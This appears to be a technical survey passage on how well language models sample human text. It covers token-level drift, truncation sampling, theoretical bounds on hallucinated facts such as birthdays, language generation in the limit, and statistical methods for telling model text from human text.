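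But noise can also enter one token at a time. Suppose that a model gives 0.46% of its probability to nonsense at every token and is otherwise perfect. Its extra loss is −ln 0.9954 = 0.0046 nats per token, the same as before. The probability that a text of 1,000 tokens contains no nonsense is 0.9954^1000, or 1%, so 99 out of 100 such texts again contain some, as do 60 out of 100 passages of 200 tokens. A prompt doesn't help here, because the noise can come at any point. The impossible splits in the smallest GPT-2 are a mild example from a real model.

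### One mistake leads to another

The model often doesn't recover after a piece of nonsense, so a reader sees more than an occasional wrong word. In training, the model predicts the next token after beginnings that people wrote. When it generates text, its own tokens, including the odd ones, become part of the beginning. After a mistake, it has to continue a text unlike any in its corpus. The loss on human text doesn't measure how good its probabilities are in that situation, because human text never includes such beginnings.

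Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, demonstrate this with a much simpler model, which counts how often each word follows the previous four. They mixed in a uniform distribution over all words to avoid probabilities of zero. The model wrote sensible phrases until it drew a word from the uniform distribution. The last four words were then a combination that did not appear in its training text, so it had no counts for the next word and drew that from the uniform distribution too. One medical sentence, for example, ended in "exchanged Volvo compositionsbackground prostate".

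Neural networks usually fail more gradually, because they treat similar beginnings alike. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured how GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word changed as it wrote. The model's perplexity was 23.7 on real text but rose to 61.2 in its own long passages. The effect also appeared in three other models, two of which were LSTMs, an older type.

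They also show that a low loss gives hardly any guarantee against this. Their proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance between two distributions:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

KL divergence is measured in nats for the whole text, so it grows with length. At 0.16 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 160 nats, and the right side of the inequality is 8.9. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the inequality does not restrict it. It would do so only if the divergence were below 2 nats for the whole text, or 0.002 nats per token.

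### Newer base models under unaltered sampling

The drift seen in GPT-2's samples also occurs in newer models. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested four families of base models, including Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion. The models used unaltered sampling to continue 5,000 examples each of Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems, for up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers compared each model's uncertainty at each position in its own text with its loss at the same position in the human continuation. The loss stayed level or fell slightly, while the uncertainty kept rising.

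Larger models were better, but not by much. In the two newer families, a model ten times as large had about 74% as much error on articles and stories, and about 45% as much on code. In the two older families, size made almost no difference for articles and stories.

Cao and colleagues offer an explanation based on rare items. They imagine a model that goes off course whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token after m training examples shrinks in proportion to

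m^(1/α − 1)

The measured α for code is 1.5, so ten times as much data cuts this chance by more than half. For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero. More data hardly helps there because it also brings in new rare words. The prediction fits the results fairly well, but three collections of text are too few to confirm it. The developers of three of the four model families also haven't published what they trained on.

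Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-3B. Under unaltered sampling, its vocabulary was about as varied as people's, but its text had an average perplexity of 38.1, compared with 14.3 for human text. A few extreme passages probably dominate these averages, because top-k sampling with k = 1,000 gave 73.7, even though it excludes the least probable tokens and should make the text more predictable. None of these studies covers the base models behind the leading assistants of 2026.

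Noise affects assistants less, since post-training narrows their output. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested thirteen assistants on school mathematics and exam questions. Six lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the exam questions when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, mainly because they wrote until they reached the length limit or never gave an answer. Truncation recovered most of these losses. Where accuracy remained stable, no form of truncation improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, though 50 questions per task were too few to rule out a gain of up to 9 points.

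Nguyen and colleagues reported that a Mistral model at a temperature of 1.5 solved 18% of school mathematics problems with min-p and under 1% with nucleus sampling. At 0.7, nucleus sampling did slightly better. According to La Rosa, min-p's advantage disappeared when a reanalysis in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) tested the same number of settings for every rule.

### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

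Hewitt and colleagues explain why truncation works by describing a trained network as a mixture at every token:

Q(w | s) = λ P(w | s) + (1 − λ) U(w | s)

Here s is the text so far, w is the next word, and U is a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Training produces this smoothing because the network can't determine exactly which words are impossible, so it assigns every word a little probability.

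With λ = 0.95 and 50,000 tokens, smoothing adds only one in a million to each token's probability, but this adds up to one draw in twenty across all tokens. If a token's probability is clearly higher than one in a million, the excess must come from P. A low threshold would therefore remove all the impossible words while keeping every word that P makes reasonably likely. On this view, truncation estimates the support of P.

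The mixture is an idealisation, but it fits LeBrun and colleagues' results with an artificial language, where networks gave random strings too much probability and rare sentences too little. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a true probability above zero. Such a token can still come up far too often. They also use another source of error, the softmax bottleneck. As Aboulalaâ describes, a network computes the scores of all its tokens from one list of a few thousand numbers that represents the text so far. With tens of thousands of tokens, it can't produce every possible combination of probabilities.

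The mixture also shows a flaw in nucleus sampling. After "Donald" at the start of a document, GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. With p = 0.95, nucleus sampling removes every other continuation, even those with a probability of 0.01 or more, which are very unlikely to be noise. Hewitt and colleagues propose a rule that lowers the threshold when many words are possible and never removes a word above a small fixed probability. In 294 comparisons of long documents, people judged the new rule's endings more plausible in 159 cases and nucleus sampling's in 118. An automatic comparison with human text found almost no difference between the two rules.

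Every form of truncation makes some human texts impossible. Suppose that only 2% of the tokens people write fall outside the set that a rule keeps. The probability that a passage of 200 tokens contains none of them is 0.98^200, or 1.8%. The rule then gives zero probability to about 98% of such passages, and its total variation distance from P is at least 0.98. Most of the excluded passages would contain only a few unexpected words, such as an unusual surname. Hewitt and colleagues warn that truncation may stop models from mentioning names and topics that are already rare.

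This tradeoff is avoidable in principle. Braverman and colleagues prove that raising the probability of each whole text to a suitable power, then rescaling, makes the model's uncertainty match its loss on human text without increasing that loss. Unlike changing the temperature token by token, this would require adding up the probabilities of all possible texts. Cao and colleagues prove that an efficient method exists if another model can predict how uncertain the language model will be about the text after each candidate token. Ahmed and Singh used this idea in a decoding rule that estimates future uncertainty for a few candidates. They report better stories and summaries than with top-k, nucleus sampling or min-p, but other language models did much of the judging.

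### A noisy tail or a poor sampler

The case for calling GPT-2 a good sampler with a noisy tail is that a simple method repairs its output. Nucleus sampling only sorts the probabilities of possible next words and cuts off the smallest. It contains no knowledge of grammar or the world, so if its output is coherent, that knowledge must already be in Q. The size of the improvement supports this. On MAUVE, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing, Hewitt and colleagues list 0.37 for GPT-2 Medium with unaltered sampling and about 0.92 with nucleus sampling. On this view, the model has learned which words can follow, and training forced it to add a little noise.

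However, a perfect language model wouldn't need truncation, because unaltered sampling would already draw words with the right probabilities. Someone also has to choose p by comparing the output with human text, so the truncated sampler uses information that didn't come from the model. The noise also spreads beyond the tail, because after a few odd words even the most probable continuations can be wrong. Newer base models still drift in this way. Truncation hides the drift but doesn't restore P, because it also removes rare words that people do use.

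Which answer is right depends mainly on the length of the text. For one token after a human beginning, the first answer is close to the truth, because the noise affects few draws and does little harm. For passages of hundreds of tokens, the second is more accurate, because unaltered GPT-2 writes many passages that hardly anyone would write, and truncated GPT-2 can't write most of the passages that people do. Truncated GPT-2 produces more readable text from a narrower distribution, which is enough for many uses but is not a sample of human text.

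## Birthdays and the false statements of a well-fitted model

Truncation can't remove false statements the way it can remove nonsensical words, because a wrong date fits into a sentence as smoothly as the right one. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The researchers argue that a model fitted to text will make errors of this kind even if the text contains none.

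### A language model as a judge of validity

In the argument, every plausible text belongs to either a finite set V of valid texts or a finite set E of errors. The training text comes from the distribution P and contains no errors, so P(E) = 0. The model's error rate is Q(E), the probability that a text drawn from the model is an error.

Now consider the task of judging whether a text is valid. Half of the test consists of texts drawn from P, and the other half of errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a judge if we accept a text x when Q(x) > 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. If this judge gets a share m of the test wrong, then

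Q(E) ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that Q and P give to the accepted texts.

The judge can make a mistake by accepting an error. Each error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes each accepted error with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to Q(E) as to m.

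The judge also makes a mistake when it rejects a valid text. Let R be the set of rejected texts. The valid texts in R make up P(R)/2 of the test, so they add P(R) to 2m. By the definition of δ, the model gives R a probability of at least P(R) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this belongs to valid texts, because R contains at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least P(R) − δ − |V|/|E|, belongs to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

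Suppose every text states the birthday of one of 100 people, each equally likely to come up. There are 100 valid texts and 36,400 errors. The model has learned all the names but only 80 of the dates. If it gives each of the other 20 people the correct total probability of 1% and spreads this evenly over 365 dates, each statement about them falls just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The judge therefore rejects the 20 true statements about these people along with the false ones. Those 20 make up 10% of the test, so m = 0.1, and δ = 0. The bound is 0.197, and the actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199.

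The same model could distribute its probability in other ways:

| Model | Error rate | δ | Extra loss per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes about the other 20 people 20% of the time | 19.9% | 0 | 1.7 bits |
| Writes about them 1% of the time | 1.0% | 0.19 | 2.3 bits |
| Never writes about them | 0 | 0.20 | infinite |
| Always writes "I don't know" | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| Perfect model, Q = P | 0 | 0 | 0 |

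A model can avoid errors by staying silent about people whose birthdays it doesn't know, but this raises its loss, so training works against it. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all accepted texts by a factor s and rescale everything to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss as a function of s is the accepted texts' probability under Q minus their probability under P. The absolute value of this slope is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training should bring δ close to zero for the same reason that it makes base models calibrated. A δ of zero is a much weaker condition than full calibration, since even the uniform distribution over all texts meets it.

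The bound is weak when errors don't greatly outnumber valid texts. For a yes-or-no question, |V|/|E| is 1, and the right side can't rise above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions and apply it to an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after both, and likewise "his mind". It is therefore wrong at least half the time. More data would not help, because this error comes from the form of the model.

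### Facts that occur only once

A developer can't count the people a corpus leaves out but can estimate how often they would come up, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose each of the N statements in a corpus has probability μ of being about a certain person. The corpus omits this person with probability (1 − μ)^N, so the person adds μ(1 − μ)^N on average to the probability that the next statement is about someone new. The person occurs exactly once with probability Nμ(1 − μ)^(N−1), which adds μ(1 − μ)^(N−1) on average to the share of statements about people who occur once. These two amounts are almost equal for a rare person, and their sums over all people differ by at most 1/N. The share of statements about people who occur once therefore estimates the probability that the next statement is about someone new.

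The estimate needs a large sample. In the corpus of ten texts about rain and snow, three texts occurred once, so the estimate is 0.3, but the true probability of drawing a text outside that corpus is 0.13.

If 20% of the birthday statements in a large corpus are about people who occur once, a well-fitted model should write about people missing from the corpus roughly 20% of the time. Nearly all of these statements will be false. Kalai and colleagues assume that birthdays are uniformly random and independent of each other, so the corpus contains no information about the missing ones. We can therefore imagine drawing the missing dates after training. The judge does no better than chance on a missing person, whichever of the 365 possible statements it accepts. So m is at least about 10%, and the bound doubles this to give an error rate of at least about 20%.

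The people who occur once are in the corpus, and the model may have memorised their dates. They matter only because their number indicates how many others are missing. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If a corpus gives Einstein's birthday eight times and two other birthdays once each, two of the three people occur once, but they account for two of the ten statements, or 20%.

The exact theorem subtracts some further terms. If r is the share of statements about people who occur once, then with a probability of at least 99%

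Q(E) ≥ r − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With r = 20% and δ = 0, this guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% for a million statements, 18.0% for a hundred million and 19.3% for ten billion. "At least 20%" is therefore a rule of thumb for very large corpora. That figure can't be raised much, because a program that memorises every date in the corpus and guesses the others at random has an error rate of at most about r.

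Real models probably do worse than this program. The theorem counts every fact in the corpus as learned, but networks underestimate the probability of rare sentences and often learn a fact in only one direction. But many facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. For example, a person's name is a clue to their native language, so a model can guess the language better than chance.

The theorem also allows for "I don't know" in the training text, but such answers are of limited help. If 5% of the answers to a question about an obscure poet's birthday are "I don't know", a model that fits this text will give that answer 5% of the time, even if it has no information about the date. The 5% reflects how often the writers didn't know the birthday, which has little to do with what the model has learned. On the web the share is probably even lower, since people who don't know a birthday seldom write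 about it.

### Error-free text and real text

The perfect model in the last row of the table is perfectly calibrated and makes no errors. The title of Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper on arbitrary facts, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", is therefore too strong if taken literally. Calibration leads to errors only in a model that lacks some of the facts, as every model estimated from a finite corpus does. The perfect model would need every birthday that anyone might write down, including those the corpus never mentions.

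Real text contains errors, such as mistakes in factoring homework, so P(E) is above zero, and a perfect sampler repeats these errors as often as people make them. A model trained on a larger corpus would only match this rate more closely. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and leave it out of their theorems, noting that it should only raise the error rate. A trained model therefore repeats people's mistakes and also guesses wrongly where the corpus gave it no information, but only the wrong guesses make it a worse sampler of human text.

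Conversely, a model that only says "I don't know" is always right, if we count that answer as valid, but it is useless as an estimate of P. Truthfulness and closeness to P are separate goals, and the log loss measures only closeness to P.

### Whether false statements are avoidable

Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that language models can't avoid hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods. A system that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. By their bound, such a system must have a large δ, so it can't be a base model with a low loss.

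The researchers' proof never uses the order of the words, so it applies to any system that estimates a distribution over whole texts. They make this point in reply to another common view, that models make false statements because they write one word at a time. On that view, a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to produce some date. The researchers add that people also speak one word at a time. Their reply is correct about the bound, but early words can still commit a model to an error it might otherwise have avoided, as the forking experiments showed.

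A third proposal is to let models search for the answer. Search supplies missing facts, but it can fail, and it doesn't help with calculation mistakes. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got it right by spelling the word letter by letter. The prompt contained the information needed, so this error has a different cause from the birthday error.

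The evidence from assistants is weaker than the theory. When the researchers asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama each made one up, but these are single examples from 2025. Post-training can also change an assistant's δ, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to assistants.

For assistants, the researchers have a second explanation, which is that developers train them to do well on tests that reward guessing. A random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" scores nothing for certain. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected score is

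p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p > t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing a birthday loses almost nine points on average. The calculation shows what the tests reward. How much of assistants' guessing comes from the tests is an empirical question that it leaves open.

### Generation as a game without probabilities

Kalai and colleagues need probabilities to define an error rate, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) do without them in *Language Generation in the Limit*. Here a language is an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language, K, from a list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, then lists the strings of K one at a time in any order, eventually including every one. After each string, a generator has to produce a string of its own, with no feedback on whether its earlier strings were right. The generator wins if, from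 some point on, every string it produces belongs to K and hasn't yet appeared in the adversary's list.

The game resembles an older one that Mark Gold introduced in 1967. In Gold's game, the player has to name K itself and wins if the guesses are correct from some point on. Gold and later Dana Angluin showed that winning is impossible for most interesting lists of languages, including simple ones such as the regular languages, which machines with finite memory can recognise.

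A list of number sets shows the difference, with numbers standing in for strings:

- L₁ contains all positive whole numbers.
- L₂ contains the even numbers.
- For n ≥ 3, Lₙ contains the even numbers up to 2n and, beyond that, only the multiples of 2ⁿ. For example, L₃ is 2, 4, 6, 8, 16, 24, … and L₅ is 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 32, 64, ….

No player can always name K. Suppose the adversary lists the numbers of L₃. The player must eventually name L₃, since the adversary might keep listing its numbers forever. The adversary then picks an n so large that Lₙ contains everything listed so far, fills in the missing even numbers up to 2n, and continues with Lₙ until the player names it. If the adversary repeats this step forever, it lists every even number, so K is L₂, but the player has named a wrong language infinitely many times.

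Generating is easier because it only requires a string that is sure to be in K. A generator can produce one without identifying K if it works from a language that lies entirely inside K.

### The algorithm step by step

The generator can't rely here on assuming L₁ until the adversary lists something outside it, then moving on to L₂, and so on. L₁ contains everything, so no listed number can rule it out, and the generator might go on producing odd numbers forever.

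The algorithm of Kleinberg and Mullainathan looks at the first t languages in step t and discards those that lack a number already listed. It calls a remaining language critical if it lies inside every remaining language that comes before it. Critical languages are therefore nested, each one inside the one before. The algorithm takes the last of them and outputs its smallest number that the adversary hasn't listed. If K is the set of even numbers and the adversary lists them in order, the game goes like this:

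| Step | Adversary's number | Last critical language | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | L₁ | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | L₂ | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | L₃ | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | L₄ | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | L₅ | 32 |
| 6 | 12 | L₆ | 64 |

The first output is wrong and all later ones are right, although the algorithm uses the correct language only in step 2.

The proof that this always works is short. Only finitely many languages come before K in the list. Each of them that doesn't contain all of K lacks some string of K, which the adversary must eventually list. Once that has happened for all of them, every earlier language still consistent with the listed strings contains K, so K is critical and stays critical. When the algorithm looks far enough down the list to include K, the last critical language is either K or a subset of K, so every output is valid. A version for actual computers compares the languages only up to some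 finite number and raises that number as needed.

The result holds for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list, but it doesn't limit how many errors come first. For a finite collection, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a fixed number of examples is enough. They also extend the game to prompts, where the output must begin with a given string. This works as long as every prompt has arbitrarily long continuations in every candidate language.

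### Validity against coverage

From step 3 on, the algorithm in the table outputs only powers of two, and it never produces 10, 12 or 14. It outputs only nine of the first 1,000 even numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm could keep narrowing like this and asked whether every valid generator must do the same.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) replace the adversary's list with random samples from a distribution whose support is K. They require the set of strings a model can produce to eventually match the unseen strings of K exactly. A large class of generators, including next-token predictors, can achieve this only if K can also be identified. Identification is impossible for most collections of languages, so a model of this class with full coverage must usually produce invalid strings too.

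A month later, in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), the same researchers removed the restriction to certain generators. They also considered a weaker requirement that lets a generator miss finitely many strings of K. Generators can meet this requirement for somewhat more collections, but still not for the regular languages.

It is also impossible for our number sets. Suppose that at each step the generator gives the whole set of numbers it could produce. As long as the adversary might be listing Lₙ, a valid generator must eventually drop the infinitely many even numbers outside Lₙ. The adversary then moves on to a larger n. If K turns out to be the even numbers, the generator has repeatedly left out infinitely many of them.

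*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes a further relaxation that lets the generator make errors forever, as long as its set is closer to K than to any other candidate. This doesn't help in general either. The follow-up by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proves that if a generator can have a property for only one language at a time, it can't achieve that property for K unless K is identifiable. One such property is having a lower perplexity on K than on every other candidate.

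Kalavasis and colleagues show that negative examples remove the conflict. If the generator also receives strings labeled "not in K", valid generation with full coverage is possible for every countable collection. They suggest that feedback during post-training could provide such examples. Ordinary training text doesn't, since nobody labels the statements missing from it as false.

### How much a valid generator can cover

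Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, ask for a fixed share of K instead of nearly all of it. They order the strings of K and measure what fraction of the first n the generator ever produces. The lower density is the lowest level this fraction keeps returning to as n grows. For example, the powers of two have a lower density of zero among the even numbers. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that stays valid and whose output always has a lower density of at least 1/8 in K.

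No deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows K. The adversary can always list the first string that neither side has used, so it takes half of them.

For some collections, any algorithm that works by guessing a language inside K must guess ever thinner languages infinitely often, though it can also return to K itself infinitely often. Our number sets are one such collection, because only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ even numbers is a multiple of 2ⁿ. The output can still have positive density, because everything the algorithm produces while its guesses are broad counts permanently.

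Kleinberg and Wei later reached 1/2, and *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a much simpler algorithm with the same guarantee. Unlike the original, it considers another language only after its current guess has survived for an exponentially growing number of steps. If an adversary lists the even numbers in order, 12 rules out L₅ long before the algorithm would reach it, so the algorithm stays with L₂ and outputs the smallest unused even number. If the adversary must fix its order in advance, a randomised version reaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, the best possible.

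A generator can have a density of 1 and still leave ever longer holes, for example by skipping the n strings after position 2ⁿ for every n. In human text, such a hole could be a rare subject or dialect that the generator never produces. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) therefore measures breadth on all large windows of the ordering instead of only from its beginning, and finds that the conflict between breadth and validity returns. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) also distinguishes two notions of density.

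### Birthdays in the game

These guarantees depend on the collection being countable. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study uncountable collections and let the generator make errors forever at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they construct a collection that a generator can generate from with that error rate but no lower. For another collection, the adversary can prevent any given generator from ever producing a correct string.

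Birthdays are a simple example of the second kind. Suppose there are infinitely many people, and each language contains one statement per person giving that person's birthday. If every possible assignment of dates is allowed, there are uncountably many languages. A new valid string has to be about someone the adversary hasn't mentioned, and the adversary can always choose an assignment in which the generator's date for that person is wrong. If we allow only assignments that follow some computable rule, the collection is countable and the generator eventually wins, but arbitrary facts follow no such rule. The generator can also win if every language includes "I don't know this person's birthday" for each person, because it can then avoid ever stating a date.

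### Membership and frequency

Bottou and Schölkopf treat plausible texts as members of a set, like K. The game shows that membership requires little. Cai and colleagues describe a generator of English that calls itself good in every sentence and adds another "very" each time. This generator wins the game because every sentence is new and valid.

Density is a stricter requirement, but it depends on the order of the strings. If we list the even numbers so that powers of two alternate with the rest, the powers of two have a density of 1/2, and the narrow generator that produces only them looks broad. Someone has to choose the order, much as someone has to choose which circumstances count in a counterfactual frequency. Cai and colleagues reduce this problem by achieving the same density in any finite number of orders at once.

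Even when the strings are well ordered, density counts each one once. People write "Happy birthday" millions of times and most other sentences only once. A sampler of human text has to reproduce that difference, but the game doesn't reward doing so. A generator that produced every valid string exactly once would make no errors, but its output would look nothing like a sample of what people write.

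## Telling model text from human text

If a model's distribution Q equals the target P, no test can distinguish the model's texts from human ones. If the two differ, the best possible test would measure the difference. Nobody can run that test on a real model, because P is unknown. Researchers instead use human judges, statistics and trained classifiers, each of which detects only some of the differences.

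### The ideal judge

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a judge sees a text from P or a text from Q, and the judge knows both distributions. The best strategy is to name whichever distribution gives the text the higher probability. The judge is then right with probability

½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)) = (1 + TV)/2

where TV is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The first equation holds because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference, and the probabilities in P and Q together add up to 2. Half the sum of the absolute differences over all texts is exactly how much P and Q differ on the set of texts that are more probable under P than under Q.

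The toy source of rain and snow can serve as P, and the machine that reprints its corpus of ten texts can serve as Q:

| Text | Source | Reprinting machine | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain fell | 0.378 | 0.4 | machine |
| snow fell | 0.224 | 0.3 | machine |
| rain | 0.060 | 0.1 | machine |
| snow | 0.080 | 0.1 | machine |
| rain fell again | 0.130 | 0.1 | source |
| any other text | 0.128 | 0 | source |

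The texts in the last two rows are more probable under the source by 0.030 and 0.128. The distance is the sum of these differences, 0.158, so the judge is right 58% of the time. The judge can be certain only about a text outside the corpus.

A real judge can't do better than the ideal one, so their accuracy puts a lower limit on the TV distance. A judge who is right 80% of the time shows that TV is at least 0.6. A judge who does no better than chance doesn't show that TV is small, because a better judge might succeed. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) explains that a judge who looks at only a few features of a text can show that a model is poor but not that it is good.

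### Small differences in long texts

An ideal judge can add up the evidence from every token. After reading a text x, the judge's log-odds in favour of P are

ln [P(x)/Q(x)] = Σ ln [P(w | s)/Q(w | s)]

where the sum runs over the tokens w, each with its preceding text s. For texts from P, the average of this quantity is KL(P‖Q). A divergence of 0.01 nats per token therefore gives average log-odds of 10 over 1,000 tokens, or odds of e^10, about 22,000 to 1.

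It takes very little to produce 0.01 nats. Suppose ten common words each make up 1% of human text and 1.5% of a model's text, and all other words are slightly rarer to compensate. The divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.15) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.85) = 0.011 nats per word

No reader would find such a text strange. If the differences are small and spread evenly over the text, the log-odds roughly follow a normal distribution whose variance is twice its mean, and we can estimate how often the ideal judge is right:

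| Tokens | Average log-odds | Odds | Ideal judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 to 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 59% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 99% |

At the 0.16 nats per token that one scaling-law fit gives for Chinchilla, the judge would reach the last row after about 60 tokens.

Divergence is an average, so it can be misleading when the differences are not spread evenly. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a model that is perfect except that it can never produce one particular sentence. Its divergence is infinite, but the ideal judge does barely better than chance because that sentence hardly ever comes up. A small divergence, however, does guarantee that no judge can do much better than chance. By Pinsker's inequality, the ideal judge's accuracy exceeds 50% by at most √(KL/8), where KL is the divergence for the whole text.

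### Detectors and tests for training texts

Many automatic detectors try to estimate the ratio Q(x)/P(x). A result of Neyman and Pearson implies that no test catches more model texts, at the same rate of false alarms, than one that applies a threshold to this ratio. A developer can compute Q(x) from the model but needs a substitute for P(x). Some detectors use a second language model. Others make many slightly altered versions of the text and compare the original's probability with the average for those versions.

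*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same ratio is the best test of whether a text was in a model's training data. The proof assumes a model that fits its corpus perfectly, as the reprinting machine does. Suppose a text has a true probability of one in a hundred million and occurs once in a corpus of a million texts. The machine then writes it 100 times as often as the source does. This factor of 100 also measures how strongly the text's presence in the corpus supports the view that it was added on purpose rather than drawn by chance.

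Real models memorise only some of their training text, so the researchers also tested whether methods for one task work on the other in practice. They ranked 15 methods from the two fields on both tasks. To test recognition of training data, they used five kinds of text from the Pile and five Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. To test detection of model text, they used eight kinds of text and three open generators, two of them chat models. The rank correlation between the two tasks was 0.66, and 0.78 among the ten methods that were best at recognising training data.

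A detector called Binoculars came first on average in both. It divides one model's loss on a text by the average loss that model would have on tokens predicted by a second model. A low ratio means the text is less surprising than expected given its context.

One exception is a method that divides a text's loss by its size after ordinary file compression. It ranked tenth at identifying training data but fourteenth at detecting model text. Model text has a lower loss than human text and also compresses better, so the two effects largely cancel in the ratio. The researchers note that their proof concerns the best possible test and doesn't by itself imply that imperfect methods will rank the same on both tasks.

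### MAUVE

Instead of judging single texts, we can compare two collections. The best-known method is the one that Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MAUVE*. They distinguish two errors. A model may write texts that people hardly ever write, which makes KL(Q‖P) large, or fail to write texts that people do write, which makes KL(P‖Q) large. Truncation makes the second divergence infinite, so they compare each distribution with a mixture of both:

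R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

R gives positive probability to every text that P or Q can produce, so both divergences from it are finite. Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives a point with the coordinates

exp(−c × KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c × KL(P‖R))

where c is a constant that sets the scale. The points form a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. The score is 1 if the distributions are equal and lower otherwise.

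Nobody can compute these sums over all texts, so the method samples some, usually several thousand human and several thousand model texts. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the embeddings into clusters of similar texts. The shares of the human texts and of the model texts that fall in each cluster then replace P and Q.

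Suppose there are three clusters: news, recipes and endless repetition. Half of the human texts are news and half are recipes. The model writes news 80% of the time, repeats itself 20% of the time and never writes a recipe. Both ordinary divergences are infinite, but with c = 1 the mixtures give:

| λ | KL(Q‖R) | KL(P‖R) | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | (0.95, 0.39) |
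| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.22 | (0.74, 0.81) |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.02 | (0.45, 0.98) |

The area under the whole curve is about 0.86. A larger c would lower it, so scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same c.

If this model started writing recipes half of the time and news the other half, it would score 1, even if every recipe were the same one for pancakes. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, state that the divergence between texts equals the divergence between clusters plus the average divergence within clusters. The method ignores the second part, so it underestimates the divergence, and they found that the underestimate is large in practice.

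Pimentel and colleagues also tested how changes to a text affect its cluster. Shuffling the sentences noticeably changed the cluster, but removing every "a" and "the" hardly affected the scores, even though an ideal judge would spot the missing articles at once. They still consider such clusters useful for ranking models, because strong models rarely make grammatical errors and differ more in coherence. According to *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), the score's usefulness depends on the embedding. A high score is therefore evidence that model and human text match in the features the embedding represents.

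### Loss on a model's own samples

A simpler check compares a model's loss on human text with its loss on its own samples. A perfect model has the same loss on both, so a gap proves the model is wrong. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to test whether models estimate the distribution of what people say in conversations.

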